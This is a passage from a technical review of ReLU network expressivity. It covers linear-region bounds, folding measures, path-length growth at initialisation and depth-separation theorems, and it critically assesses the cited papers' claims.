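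Pascanu and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. If real images lie near a low-dimensional surface in the space of all possible images, then only the regions along that surface matter, and n may well be much larger than the surface's dimension. This argument is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't show that a trained network folds along such a surface.

In a small demonstration, Montúfar and colleagues trained two classifiers, each with 20 hidden units, to separate two classes with a wavy boundary between them. In the best of several runs, the network with one layer of 20 units misclassified 123 points and the one with two layers of 10 misclassified 24. They attribute the lower error to the extra linear regions that the deeper network can define, though they do not report how many regions either network had.

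### Tighter bounds and the sawtooth

The zigzag leaves one piece of each coordinate unused. Where x is negative, all units of the group are off, so the next layer receives a constant and cannot divide that piece further. Serra and colleagues rearranged the units so that this piece also covers the common interval, which replaces floor(n/d) with floor(n/d) + 1, provided that every layer has at least 3d units. For three layers of ten units and two inputs, the guaranteed number of regions rises from 35,000 to 72,576.

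For networks with a single input, they found that the maximum number of linear regions is exactly (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)…(n_L + 1) when every layer has at least three units. A network with two layers of three units can therefore have 16 regions, while the 2014 construction gives 12.

They also proved an upper bound for any number of inputs. A region with few active units passes few independent numbers to the next layer, and no later layer can recover the lost dimensions. If jᵢ stands for the number of inactive units in layer i, this leads to

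sum over all allowed (j₁, …, j_L) of C(n₁, j₁) × … × C(n_L, j_L)

where jᵢ may not exceed d, nᵢ, or the number of active units n_k − j_k in any earlier layer k. Two layers of four units with two inputs have at most 121 linear regions by this formula, so the true maximum lies somewhere between 44 and 121. The formula also makes narrow early layers costlier than narrow late ones, an effect that Serra and colleagues call a bottleneck.

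In the well-known one-dimensional case with p = 2, the zigzag is a single tent that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Composing the tent with itself through L hidden layers of two units each gives a sawtooth with 2ᴸ straight pieces. Matus Telgarsky used such sawtooths in 2015 to prove a depth separation, in which a shallow network needs far more units than a deep one to compute the same function. He counted how often each function crosses the height 1/2. Each piece of the sawtooth crosses it once. A network with one hidden layer of m units has at most m + 1 pieces on a line, so it crosses at most m + 1 times. Such a network would need at least 1,023 units to match the sawtooth that ten layers produce with 20 units in total.

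A shallow network with far fewer units is on the wrong side of 1/2 for many of the teeth, so it can't approximate the sawtooth well. Here we can draw a conclusion about approximation error from the number of pieces, but only because all the teeth have the same height and width. A shallow network can easily approximate a function with just as many pieces if the slope barely changes between them. Nakahara and colleagues point out that Dmitry Yarotsky's 2017 proof that depth is efficient for approximating smooth functions relies on a similar sawtooth.

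Montúfar and colleagues note that small enough changes to the weights never reduce the number of linear regions, because every region has some volume. Random weights therefore have a positive chance of producing as many regions, though that chance may be very small. Stronger noise in the weights can destroy most of the regions. The weights don't need many different values. Nakahara and colleagues restricted every weight and bias to −1, 0 or 1, and still proved that the number of regions can grow polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

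### What the paper shows about hidden units

Montúfar and colleagues defined folding for a whole map, such as a layer. The map "identifies" two neighbourhoods of inputs if it sends both to the same set of outputs. They looked for signs of folding in the face network from the first section, which had hidden layers of 1,000, 1,000 and 100 units and an error of 20.49%.

Their method relies on piecewise linearity. Once an input fixes which earlier units are active, a hidden unit's weighted sum z equals u·x + c, where u is a list of weights computed by the same multiplication that gave the matrix T for the whole network. Since u has one number per pixel, it can be displayed as a picture of the pattern the unit responds to around that input. A first-layer unit has the same picture for every input. For a unit in a higher layer, they computed u for all the training faces that activated it, sorted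 the results into four clusters, and displayed one picture per cluster. The main display covers 24 of the 2,100 hidden units, plus the seven output units.

Montúfar and colleagues used a related procedure to produce the three faces that give the same output of 2.5. They took three training faces for which one third-layer unit (the 48th, according to their conference poster) had an output near 2.5, and changed each face in the direction of its u until the output was exactly 2.5. Features such as the eyebrows made no difference to the unit's output.

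This is much weaker than the folding in the theorem. Even a first-layer unit outputs 2.5 on an entire hyperplane of inputs, so its output alone can't distinguish between those images. The other 99 units of the third layer may have had different outputs for the three faces. The paper's definition of folding requires the whole layer to give the same output, which the example does not test. Unlike a first-layer unit, though, the unit in the example reached the same value through different linear functions.

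The other remark about trained networks concerns generalisation, or how well a network does on new data. The functions in the construction look complicated, but they consist of copies, which gives them what Montúfar and colleagues call an "intrinsic rigidity". They write that this "may help" deep networks generalise better than shallow ones. Pascanu and colleagues had similarly argued that a deep network would "grossly overfit", or fit accidents of its training data, if all its linear regions were independent.

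The six-layer network has 117 parameters. A linear function of two inputs has two slopes and a constant, so setting the function on each of the 11,264 regions independently would require 33,792. A large region count is therefore little evidence that a network can choose its function freely. Whether the rigidity helps depends on whether the function to be learned repeats in the same way. Neither paper tests this idea.

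### Folding needs no labels

In the strict sense from the first section, a layer is more abstract the more inputs share the same output. By that standard, the construction is very abstract. With two inputs and layers of four units, four points of the unit square share each output of the second layer, 16 share each output of the third and 64 share each output of the fourth (apart from points exactly on a fold). This merging also multiplies the regions. To respond differently to every small cube, the last layers would need separate units for each.

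The theorem's construction places folds without using labels. A fold helps a classifier when the parts it lays on top of each other belong to the same class, so the same weights can be perfect for one labelling and useless for another, as with the diamond network. If the label repeats in every small square, for example, a few units in the last layer are enough to classify the whole pattern.

The construction doesn't reproduce the fall in layer perplexity either, which went from nearly 1,000 to about 1 in the trained networks of Davel and colleagues. Each folding layer in this example uses four layer patterns on the unit square. If the inputs are spread evenly over the square, the four patterns are equally common in the first layer. The tent keeps the inputs evenly spread, so the patterns are equally common in every later folding layer too. Perplexity is therefore 4 at every depth, even for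 a single class, provided that the class has the same shape in every copy. A network can thus merge more and more inputs with depth while each layer divides its inputs as finely as the one before.

### Measuring folding in trained networks

Keup and Helias (2022), in *Origami in N dimensions*, argue that fully connected classifiers separate classes mainly by folding. They mean a different kind of fold, one that keeps all points distinct, like a crease in a sheet of paper. For example, the pair of units max(0, x) and max(0, −x) bends a line into a right angle. If one class lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and the other lies outside, no single cut separates them on the original line, but one straight cut across the corner does. Points merge only when the next layer adds the two outputs, as in the 2014 construction. Keup and Helias also discuss merging, but consider it less powerful because it loses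 information.

They tested the idea on ten networks with two hidden layers of 100 units, trained to classify poker hands from ten numbers that describe five cards. They reasoned that if a fold exposes an inner class, the units that make the fold should have a z near zero for that class and values on both sides of zero for the surrounding class, so the surrounding class's distribution of z should have two peaks. The distributions were close to a single bell curve before training, but afterwards many units had several peaks for some class. Silencing ten of the units with the clearest double peaks reduced accuracy considerably, while silencing ten of the others had only a small effect.

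As Keup and Helias acknowledge, the data are not ideal for this test, because card values are discrete and produce several peaks on their own. But the result still matters for the claim about class-specific units, because a unit that folds in this way is active for only part of a class and so is not class-specific. Such units would fit Davel and colleagues' observations of early layers better than their observations of late ones.

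A direct measure of folding arrived in 2025. Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*, walk in a straight line from one input to another and record the activation pattern at each step. The distance between two patterns is the number of units that differ. Their measure is

χ = 1 − (largest distance from the starting pattern) / (total number of switches along the way)

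If no unit switches back, the two quantities are equal and χ is 0. This is always true with one hidden layer, because a straight line crosses a flat boundary at most once. A unit can switch back only in later layers, where boundaries can bend.

As the input to the sawtooth network moves from 0 to 1, only one unit in each layer switches. It switches once in the first layer, twice in the second, four times in the third and so on. With L layers there are 2ᴸ − 1 switches, but the activation pattern never differs from the starting pattern in more than L units. So χ is 1/3 for two layers, 4/7 for three and 0.99 for ten.

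For their main experiment, Lewandowski and colleagues trained networks with 60 hidden units on MNIST, with the units arranged in anything from two layers of 30 to ten layers of 6. They computed χ along paths between test images, using about a million paths for each of the 100 ordered pairs of digits. The typical value rose with the number of layers (correlation 0.987) but stayed well below the values of up to 0.8 in a hand-made fractal network. There was much less folding in networks that had trained badly.

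The evidence for this correlation is limited. It comes from the best of five random starts, only two of which reached the target accuracy. Even in the best series, accuracy fell from above 95% to about 85% in the deepest network. Since the total number of units was fixed, deeper networks were also narrower, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of depth and width. The typical values also exclude every path with χ = 0, which made up about 65% of paths in the network with two layers of 30 units.

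In larger networks nearly every path folded (97% with two layers of 300 units and 99% with three layers of 200), compared with 35% and 44% in networks of the same depth with a tenth of the units. A path counts as folded if even one unit switches back, and a larger network has more units that might. The size of the non-zero values hardly changed. *The Space Between* (Lewandowski, Heinzl and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, highlights this stability because the larger networks should have many more linear regions. Evidently, the number of regions in trained networks can increase without a matching increase in the amount of folding.

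Lewandowski and colleagues suspect that folding helps a network generalise, and the follow-up proposes a training objective that rewards folding, though they had not yet tested this objective. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) cites the MNIST results as showing that learned invariances take the form of folds, but the measurements do not support a claim that strong. χ counts units that switch back, and a unit can switch back without the layer's output returning to its earlier value, so a high χ does not show that a layer treats two inputs alike.

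Only one of these measurements involves labels. In a footnote, Lewandowski and colleagues report, without giving the values, that folding was significantly higher on paths between different digits than on paths between images of the same digit. They take this as a sign that the network folds the space within each class. A straight path between two similar images may never leave their class, which would leave little to fold along the way and could explain the result. But one could as easily have expected such folding to produce the opposite result, with units switching and then switching back between two images of the same digit.

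## Raghu and colleagues: an upper bound on patterns and the stretching of paths

The folding construction of Montúfar and colleagues shows that well-chosen weights give a deep network a great many linear regions. Raghu and colleagues asked what the most activation patterns are that any choice of weights can produce, and how a network with random weights typically behaves. To study random weights, they sent a path of inputs through the network and measured how much each layer lengthened it. Their upper bound on the number of patterns still holds, but their claim that paths grow exponentially with depth fails for ReLU networks with the usual starting weights.

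### A ceiling for every choice of weights

The proof of the limit goes one layer at a time. The n units of the first layer draw n hyperplanes, which make at most r(n, d) regions, the maximum from the first section. Inside one of these regions no first-layer unit switches, so every second-layer unit has a flat boundary there. The second layer therefore cuts the region with at most n hyperplanes. Each resulting piece lies in a different region of the arrangement that those hyperplanes would form in the whole space, so there are again at most r(n, d) pieces. The hyperplanes differ from region to region, but the limit doesn't. Two layers thus make at most r(n, d)² activation regions, and L layers make at most

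r(n, d)ᴸ

For a fixed number of inputs d, r(n, d) grows no faster than nᵈ, so Raghu and colleagues write the upper bound as O(n^(dL)). This bound is exponential in the depth L and polynomial in the width n.

Raghu and colleagues call the bound tight because, for fixed d and L, the number of regions in the construction of Montúfar and colleagues grows as the same power of n. The bound can still be far above the number that the construction guarantees. With two inputs and six layers of four units, the bound is 11⁶ = 1,771,561 and folding guarantees 11,264. When d is at least n, r(n, d) equals 2ⁿ and the bound is 2ᴺ at every depth, which is the number of on/off combinations of N units. The networks of Davel and colleagues fall into this case, so the theorem gives them no advantage from depth.

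To compare depths fairly, Raghu and colleagues fix the total number of units N and divide them equally among the L layers, so that n = N/L and the formula becomes (N/L)^(dL). Its logarithm, dL(ln N − ln L), increases with L as long as ln(N/L) is greater than 1, that is, until L = N/e, where each layer has about 2.7 units. Up to that point, the larger exponent from adding a layer outweighs the smaller base from narrowing the layers.

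The turning point at N/e, however, comes from the approximate formula. For 24 units and two inputs, the table compares that formula with the product r(n, d)ᴸ from the proof and with the sharper upper bound of Serra and colleagues, which accounts for the dimensions lost in narrow layers.

| Layers × units | n^(dL) | r(n, d)ᴸ | Bound of Serra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 24 | 576 | 301 | 301 |
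| 2 × 12 | 20,736 | 6,241 | 6,241 |
| 4 × 6 | 1,679,616 | 234,256 | 234,256 |
| 6 × 4 | 16,777,216 | 1,771,561 | 1,771,561 |
| 8 × 3 | 43,046,721 | 5,764,801 | 458,752 |
| 12 × 2 | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 | 531,453 |

The approximate formula peaks at eight layers, close to 24/e. Its value there is more than twice 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, the maximum number of patterns 24 units can form. The sharper bound peaks at six layers. Serra and colleagues also found that the depth with the highest bound decreases as the number of inputs increases.

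All of these figures are upper bounds, and a network may have far fewer regions than they allow. If every weight is zero, a network of any depth has one activation region. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick note that no non-trivial lower bound exists. They also note that when a network's weights bring it close to the exponential maximum, a small random change to those weights drastically reduces the number of regions.

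### Following a path of inputs

Raghu and colleagues objected to hand-made weights because nobody had shown that training produces anything like them, so they studied random weights instead. Since the full input space is too large to search, they moved the input along a path x(t), such as a circular arc between two images, and counted transitions, which are points on the path where a unit switches from one linear piece to another.

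Raghu and colleagues also used hard-tanh units, which output z when it lies between −1 and 1 and otherwise output −1 or 1. Such a unit has two boundaries instead of one, which changes the upper bound to O((2n)^(dL)). Along a straight path, a single unit can switch back to an earlier state, as in the sawtooth network, but the whole network never returns to an activation pattern it has left, because activation regions are convex.

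The trajectory length of a path is its ordinary arc length,

ℓ = ∫ ‖dx/dt‖ dt

and the same formula applies to the path's image in any layer, with that layer's outputs in place of x.

In hard-tanh networks, the outputs are bounded, so the image of a path can only become very long by going back and forth, which requires transitions. Raghu and colleagues derived growth of order √n transitions per layer by assuming weights so large that nearly every unit outputs −1 or 1. In experiments without this assumption, the number of transitions was still proportional to length.

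ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so the image of a path can grow exponentially longer with depth without adding any linear regions. For example, doubling every weight in a ReLU network without biases makes the path's image in layer k 2ᵏ times as long, but every unit still switches at the same inputs.

Raghu and colleagues' evidence that depth multiplies transitions in random networks comes mostly from bounded units rather than the ReLUs in Montúfar's theorem. They reported exponential growth in transitions for bounded units, especially tanh and hard-tanh, and compared transitions with path length in hard-tanh networks. For ReLUs they measured path length, in fully connected networks on MNIST and in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

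### The growth theorem and its missing factor

For the theorem on length, the weights are random with mean zero and variance σ²/n, so σ sets their scale. The path must not run straight towards or away from the origin. As printed, the theorem gives this lower bound for the expected length in layer k of a ReLU network:

O(σ√n / √(n + 1))ᵏ × (length of the input path)

In wide layers the factor is close to σ, so paths seem to grow exponentially with depth whenever σ is above 1. The standard initial weight variance for ReLU networks is 2/fan-in, where fan-in is the number of inputs to a unit. This corresponds to σ² = 2, which would make a path 32 times longer over ten layers.

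In *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021) found that the printed formula lacks a 2 in the denominator. The factor in the original proof approaches σ/2 in wide layers, but the last step drops the ½ as a constant. Because the expression is raised to the power k, this changes the result by a factor of 2ᵏ. Raghu and colleagues confirmed the mistake in correspondence. With the 2 restored, the theorem guarantees growth only if σ is above 2, so the variance must exceed 4/n. At the standard scale the bound is very weak, guaranteeing only that at least about 1/32 of the original length remains after ten layers.

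Price and Tanner had copied the faulty formula in *Trajectory growth lower bounds for random sparse deep ReLU networks* (2019), which also contains a simpler proof of their own. Their proof gives a factor of σ/√(2π) per layer, or about 0.4σ, so it guarantees growth only when σ is even larger, above 2.5. It also covers networks in which many weights are zero.

Suppose a small step of length s along a typical path enters a layer. Each unit's weighted sum changes by a random amount with variance σ²s²/n, so the expected squares of these changes add up to σ²s² over all n units. On average half of the units are inactive and pass nothing on, which leaves σ²s²/2. The expected squared length therefore stays the same from layer to layer at the standard value σ² = 2, grows above it and shrinks below it.

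Hanin and colleagues worked out the mean length itself. Relative to the input path, the expected length of the output path is approximately

C × √(outputs/d) × exp(−⅝ (1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/n_L))

where C is a constant close to 1. If the numbers of inputs and outputs are equal, ten hidden layers of 100 units multiply the length by about 0.94, and ten layers of 20 units by about 0.73. The average over 500 random networks of each shape followed the formula closely. The variance of the ratio is at most outputs/d, so the modest mean doesn't conceal enormous differences between networks. Convolutional networks and networks with shortcuts also shortened paths slightly, although the theorem doesn't cover them.

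Larger weights do produce exponential growth, because multiplying the standard deviation of the weights by c multiplies the expected length by c once per layer. Hanin and colleagues remark that it is unsurprising for lengths to explode at one weight scale and vanish at another. *Expected Gradients of Maxout Networks and Consequences to Parameter Initialization* (2023) extends the finding of low expected stretching to wide networks of maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums. For narrow maxout networks, its upper bound does not rule out exponential growth.

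In the original paper, Raghu and colleagues plotted lengths in a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 initialized with σ² = 2. Before training, length did not grow exponentially with depth, which they called "surprising". Despite the later correction, *Not All Lotteries Are Made Equal* (2022) repeats that length grows exponentially with depth and uses it to measure a network's expressive power.

### Paths during training

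The theorem of Hanin and colleagues covers random weights and doesn't settle how training affects path length. In the CIFAR-10 network, which had no batch normalisation, a circular path between two images became longer during training until its length grew exponentially with depth, except at the pooling layers, which combine neighbouring outputs, and the final fully connected layer. The weights grew in every layer, which could explain the longer paths. A trained network can therefore show the exponential growth that Raghu and colleagues wrongly predicted at initialisation, but one path in one network is weak evidence for a general rule.

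Whether training lengthens paths depends on the initial weights. In *Survey of Expressivity in Deep Neural Networks*, an earlier summary of the work, Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2016) reported that training on MNIST lengthened paths when σ² was initially 3 but shortened them when it was 16. They interpreted this as a compromise between being flexible enough to fit the data and being robust to small disturbances. In the second case, the first layer still lengthened the path, but all later layers shortened it.

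A related quantity is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a network can stretch the distance between any two inputs. Zhou and Schoellig (2019), in *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures*, proved an upper bound on its expected value that grows exponentially with depth if the weights are large enough. Weights at the standard scale are large enough. This doesn't contradict the result on average length, because the worst-case stretch can be far larger than the average one. But this is again only an upper bound, and the corresponding lower bound is a conjecture.

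*Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) reports measurements for ReLU networks with up to five layers of 64 units. From two layers on, a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant fell with depth before training, roughly as depth to the power −2.5, but rose with depth after training, roughly as depth to the power 2. This again suggests that training causes the growth. Four depths are too few to distinguish a power law from an exponential.

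Batch normalisation shortened paths in the CIFAR-10 experiments after the first few hundred training steps. Raghu and colleagues then replaced each normalisation layer with one that penalised path length directly. The network became about as accurate as with batch normalisation, and much more accurate than with neither type of layer.

This fits badly with the idea that longer paths mean more patterns on real data. Davel and colleagues found that batch normalisation generally raised layer perplexity, so the samples of a class used more patterns. This is only weak evidence because the two studies used different networks, but it supports the argument that length and patterns can vary independently in ReLU networks.

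### Why the initial layers matter more

Raghu and colleagues inferred from the growth theorem that a disturbance in one layer grows exponentially with the number of layers after it, so errors in early weights should lower accuracy the most. They tested this by adding noise to the weights of one layer at a time in a network trained on CIFAR-10. Noise of size 0.25 lowered accuracy by about 0.7 when added to the first layer and by only about 0.02 when added to the fifth.

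They also trained a single layer of a fully connected MNIST network and left all others at their random starting weights. They compared layers from the second hidden layer up, so that the number of trained weights was always the same. The lower the trained layer, the better the network did on both training and test images. On CIFAR-10 the order was mostly the same, although test accuracy was low throughout.

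Exponential stretching by the frozen layers cannot explain the single-layer results. The networks had hard-tanh units and σ² = 1, and the MNIST layers were 100 units wide. For hard-tanh, the appendix of the same paper bounds growth per layer by σ√((n + 1)/n). With n = 100, the bound is 1.005, which allows at most 5% growth over ten layers. The task may be easier for a lower layer because its input has passed through fewer random layers.

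Later work supports the noise result more than its explanation. In *A Theory of Random Graph Shift in Truncated-Spectrum vRKHS* (2026), weight noise also did the most harm in the first layer of a graph network. Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026), in *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, added noise to unit outputs in small sigmoid networks trained on MNIST, and the first hidden layer was again the most vulnerable. They attribute this to the size of the later weights. Each later layer multiplies the noise variance by its number of inputs times its mean squared weight, before the sigmoid dampens it. In their network with three hidden layers, these factors were about 13, 17 and 24. In a newly initialized ReLU network at the standard scale, the same product is 2, and it falls to 1 because half the units are inactive.

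Noise faded instead in another trained network. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) added noise to the input of one layer at a time in VGG-19, a deep convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The noise was 10% as large as the layer's normal input, and its relative size shrank rapidly in the layers above. They explain that noise spreads evenly over random directions, which trained weights transmit less strongly than the directions of real data. *AG-REPA* (2026), a paper on audio generation, cautions that later layers may amplify, preserve or weaken a disturbance, so early layers may not be the most sensitive.

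Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, tested each layer's importance by resetting it to its initial weights after training. In a fully connected ReLU network with three hidden layers of 256 units on MNIST, resetting the first layer ruined accuracy, while resetting any other layer barely changed it. If importance declined smoothly as fewer layers remained above, resetting the second layer should have reduced accuracy noticeably more than resetting the third. Zhang and colleagues similarly ruled out larger weight updates in early layers as the explanation, because these should have produced a gradual transition. In ResNets, the critical layers were spread through the network rather than concentrated near the input.

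### Stretching and classes

At random weights, stretching does not depend on class. Under the assumptions of Hanin and colleagues, the stretch of a small step has the same probability distribution at every input and in every direction, so a path between two images of a 3 has the same expected stretch as a path from a 3 to an 8. A class-specific layer would have to separate the 3 from the 8 while giving the two 3s similar outputs.

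Training can create that inequality. In *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured how much networks magnify small areas in different parts of input space. Magnification had no clear relation to the classes at the start, but after training it was greatest near the boundaries where the predicted class changes. In a 34-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10, the contrast between places near a boundary and places far from one was weakest in the first block of layers and strongest in the last. That network used a smooth substitute for the ReLU, but they saw similar magnification near boundaries with ReLUs.

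This result is much closer to the claim about deeper layers than the growth theorem is, but it concerns distances rather than which units are active. The measurements also cover only lines and planes between a few images. The effect appeared with one of two training methods that don't use labels, so labels aren't necessary for it.

Raghu and colleagues found that initial layers matter more in the sense that accuracy depends more strongly on their weights. A layer can be essential to accuracy without being abstract or class-specific. In the networks of Davel and colleagues, the units that responded to a mixture of classes were mostly in the first two layers, where Raghu and colleagues would expect noise to reduce accuracy most.

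The only experiment by Raghu and colleagues that involves labels is in their appendix. They took 15 random inputs, varied the weights of one layer in a random hard-tanh network, and counted the different ways the network divided the inputs into two groups. The count depended only on how many layers came after the varied one, so later layers again amplified the effect of earlier weights. However, the groups came from the network's own output and the inputs had no true classes, so the count does not measure whether a hidden unit responds to one class more than another.

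## Eldan and Shamir: what one more layer makes cheap

Montúfar, Raghu and their colleagues counted regions and patterns and measured the lengths of paths. Eldan and Shamir studied how large the error becomes when a network has one hidden layer too few. They proved that a small network with two hidden layers can compute some functions that a network with one hidden layer can't approximate closely unless its width grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

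### The theorem

For every input dimension d above some constant, there is a function g and a probability distribution over the inputs such that

- a network with two hidden layers, each with on the order of d^(19/4) units, computes g, and
- every network with one hidden layer of at most c·e^(cd) units has a mean squared error of at least c.

Here c is a positive constant that does not depend on d. The values of g lie between −2 and 2, so a network that always outputs zero has an error of at most 4. A single layer with a huge number of units can therefore reduce that error by at most a constant factor. Eldan and Shamir don't calculate c or the smallest d, so we can't tell from the theorem at what dimension the gap becomes noticeable.

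The result holds however large the shallow network's weights are. It also holds if the units aren't ReLUs, even if each unit applies a different function chosen with g in mind.

Counting regions would not have led to this result. A single layer of d² units can divide the input space into at least dᵈ regions, a number that grows faster than exponentially in d. The theorem still rules out a good approximation for large d, because d² is far below c·e^(cd). The regions all come from d² hyperplanes, and the network cannot choose its function on each region independently.

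### Why one hidden layer fails

The output of a first-layer unit depends only on the input's position along one direction, given by the unit's weights w. A network with one hidden layer of n units is therefore a sum of n functions that each vary in a single direction. The function g is nearly radial, meaning it depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin, ‖x‖, so it varies almost equally in all directions.

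Eldan and Shamir turn this contrast into a bound on the error using the Fourier transform, which describes a function as a combination of waves. Each wave corresponds to a point in a d-dimensional frequency space. The point's direction is the direction in which the wave varies, and its distance from the origin is the number of oscillations per unit length. A function that varies only along w consists of waves along w, so its transform lies on a line through the origin.

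The distribution of the inputs then thickens these lines. Eldan and Shamir choose the density φ², where φ is the Fourier transform of a function that equals 1 inside a ball of volume 1 and 0 outside it. If f is the shallow network's function, its mean squared error is

∫ (f − g)² φ² dx = ∫ (fφ − gφ)² dx

The Fourier transform preserves integrals of this kind, so the error equals the squared distance between the transforms of fφ and gφ. Multiplying f by φ spreads each point of its transform over a ball whose radius R is between √d/5 and √d/2. Each line becomes a tube of radius R, and the transform of fφ is zero outside these n tubes, whatever the weights are.

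In high dimensions, a few tubes cover very little of a large sphere. On the sphere of radius 2R, a tube contains only the points within 30 degrees of its axis. That is 13% of the sphere in three dimensions, about 0.06% in ten and roughly 10⁻³¹ in a hundred. The share shrinks as the radius grows. So unless n is exponential in d, the shallow network can contribute almost nothing at these frequencies in most directions.

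The remaining step is to find a radial function with much of its transform that far out. Such a function must change rapidly with distance from the origin. Eldan and Shamir divide the inputs whose norm lies between α√d and 2α√d, for a constant α, into on the order of d² thin concentric shells. The function is 0 on shells where the density comes too close to zero, and either +1 or −1 on each of the others. For a single shell, at least a quarter of the squared transform, after weighting by φ, lies beyond radius 2R.

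The signs matter because the high frequencies of different shells could cancel. If all the signs were equal, neighbouring shells would merge into a thick one with few edges. With random signs, the cross terms between shells average to zero, so the sum keeps, on average, as much high-frequency content as the separate shells have together. At least one choice of signs must therefore keep at least that much. The proof doesn't identify that choice, so it shows that a hard function exists without fully specifying it.

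### How two hidden layers succeed

The deeper network first approximates the square of each coordinate. With four ReLU units, for example,

max(0, x) + max(0, −x) + 2 max(0, x − 1) + 2 max(0, −x − 1)

equals x² at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and is off by at most 1/4 in between. More units give a closer fit. Adding up the results for all d coordinates gives x₁² + … + x_d², the squared norm. The second hidden layer then only has to compute a function of this one number that goes up and down with the shells. Because a ReLU network can't jump, steep slopes replace the sharp edges of the shells, and g is this smoothed version.

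Most of the units are in the first layer, where they make the squared norm precise enough to tell thin shells apart. That layer takes about d^(19/4) units, while the second needs only about d^(11/4). The first-layer estimate is higher than ReLUs need, because it uses a general bound that covers many kinds of unit. In the example above, halving the spacing between the switching points cuts the largest error to a quarter, a faster improvement than the bound assumes.

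The squared norm is the nearest thing to an abstract feature in the three papers, although no single unit outputs it. It exists only as a weighted sum that all second-layer units use, like the zigzag h in the construction of Montúfar and colleagues. Inputs with the same sum produce the same second-layer outputs, so the network treats all inputs on a sphere alike, up to the error in approximating the squares. Folding merges a limited number of separate points regardless of the task, whereas this merging suits the task because g depends only on the norm.

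A network with one hidden layer can approximate the squared norm just as well, since its output layer can add, but it can't apply another nonlinearity to the sum. A linear probe of the kind Alain and Bengio introduced, when it predicts g from the first hidden layer, forms a network with one hidden layer together with that layer, so the theorem applies to it. In any network that computes g with a first layer narrower than c·e^(cd), such a probe has an error of at least c, while a probe at the last hidden layer has none. For this one function, the theorem therefore guarantees that the target becomes easier to read out linearly with depth, as measured by squared error. The guarantee does not cover the share of inputs that a probe misclassifies.

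It doesn't extend to class-specific units. Suppose an input's label is the sign of its shell. A second-layer unit in this construction switches at one norm and is active for every input on one side of it, which generally includes many shells of both signs. The layer makes the two classes easy to separate, but its units generally respond to both. If the classes are instead the inside and outside of a single ball, a unit that switches at the ball's surface is perfectly class-specific.

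### Whether gradient descent finds the norm

Eldan and Shamir chose the weights by hand, without training. Safran and Shamir (2016), in *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks*, looked for a simpler function that a network might learn, and chose the one that equals 1 inside a ball and 0 outside. They showed that for some distribution, a network with one hidden layer has a squared error of at least order 1/d⁴ on this function unless its width is exponential in d. Each shell is the difference between two balls, so if narrower networks could approximate every ball accurately, their sum could approximate the shells, which Eldan and Shamir had shown to be impossible without exponential width.

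They then trained five networks on 500,000 points in 100 dimensions, with random directions and norms spread evenly between 0 and 2. One network had two hidden layers of 100 and 20 units and about 10,000 parameters. The other four had a single hidden layer of 100, 200, 400 or 800 units. The network with two hidden layers had a clearly lower error than all four, although the widest of them had about 80,000 parameters. Each doubling of the width reduced the error by less than the one before.

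Safran and Shamir attribute the gap to the limits of what one layer can approximate. But the theorem concerns a different distribution, so it doesn't establish that explanation for their data, and the wide networks may also have been harder to train. They compared only errors, so we can't tell from their results whether the better network's first layer computed the squared norm after training.

Safran and Lee (2021) proved in *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* that gradient descent can learn such balls. Their network has one hidden layer of sigmoid-like units and a further nonlinearity at the output, a ReLU capped at 1. For data whose distribution is the same in every direction, the necessary width, number of samples and number of training steps are all polynomial in d. The constants are very large, though. The theorem requires at least 12,000⁴ hidden units, or about 2 ×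 10¹⁶, which Safran and Lee did not try to reduce. They also proved that for some of these distributions, no efficient algorithm that returns a network without the extra nonlinearity can get the error below order 1/d⁴.

However, their hidden layer keeps its random starting weights and training changes only the output weights, so the network succeeds without learning any intermediate feature. With enough hidden units pointing in random directions, a suitable weighted sum of their outputs depends almost entirely on the input's norm.

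Ren, Zhou and Ge (2023), in *Depth Separation with Multilayer Mean-Field Networks*, trained both layers. Their target is max(0, 1 − ‖x‖), a cone that falls to zero at distance 1 from the origin. Their network averages many ReLU units into a single number, then applies further ReLU units to that number. They proved that a variant of gradient descent with infinitely small steps brings the error below any chosen ε > 0, with width and training time polynomial in d and 1/ε.

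Again, gradient descent doesn't have to discover the norm, because the network approximates a multiple of it from the start. In the plane, the average of max(0, w·x) over all unit vectors w is ‖x‖/π, and a similar formula holds in every dimension. If the network had infinitely many units, its first part would compute a multiple of the norm throughout training. In a finite network, training improves the initial approximation and learns to use it. Ren and colleagues also decided in advance that all information would pass through one number. Symmetry won't supply the parts of a shoe or a digit as it supplies the norm, so the result is weak support for the idea that training finds abstract features in general. Proofs about hierarchical targets, such as one by Allen-Zhu and Li for networks with quadratic units, address that idea more directly.

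Strong depth separations may also have little bearing on trained networks. In *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved that, under certain technical conditions, if networks with two hidden layers can't approximate a family of functions even slightly better than a trivial predictor, gradient descent on a deep network fails to learn it. For example, a deep network can represent Telgarsky's sawtooth exactly, but gradient descent barely changes the loss.

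The functions of Eldan and Shamir pass this test, because two hidden layers are enough to compute them. But passing it doesn't make a function learnable. Malach and colleagues constructed functions that are easy to compute with two hidden layers and hard with one. No efficient algorithm can learn these functions from approximate averages over the data, the kind of information gradients provide.

### High dimension or fine detail

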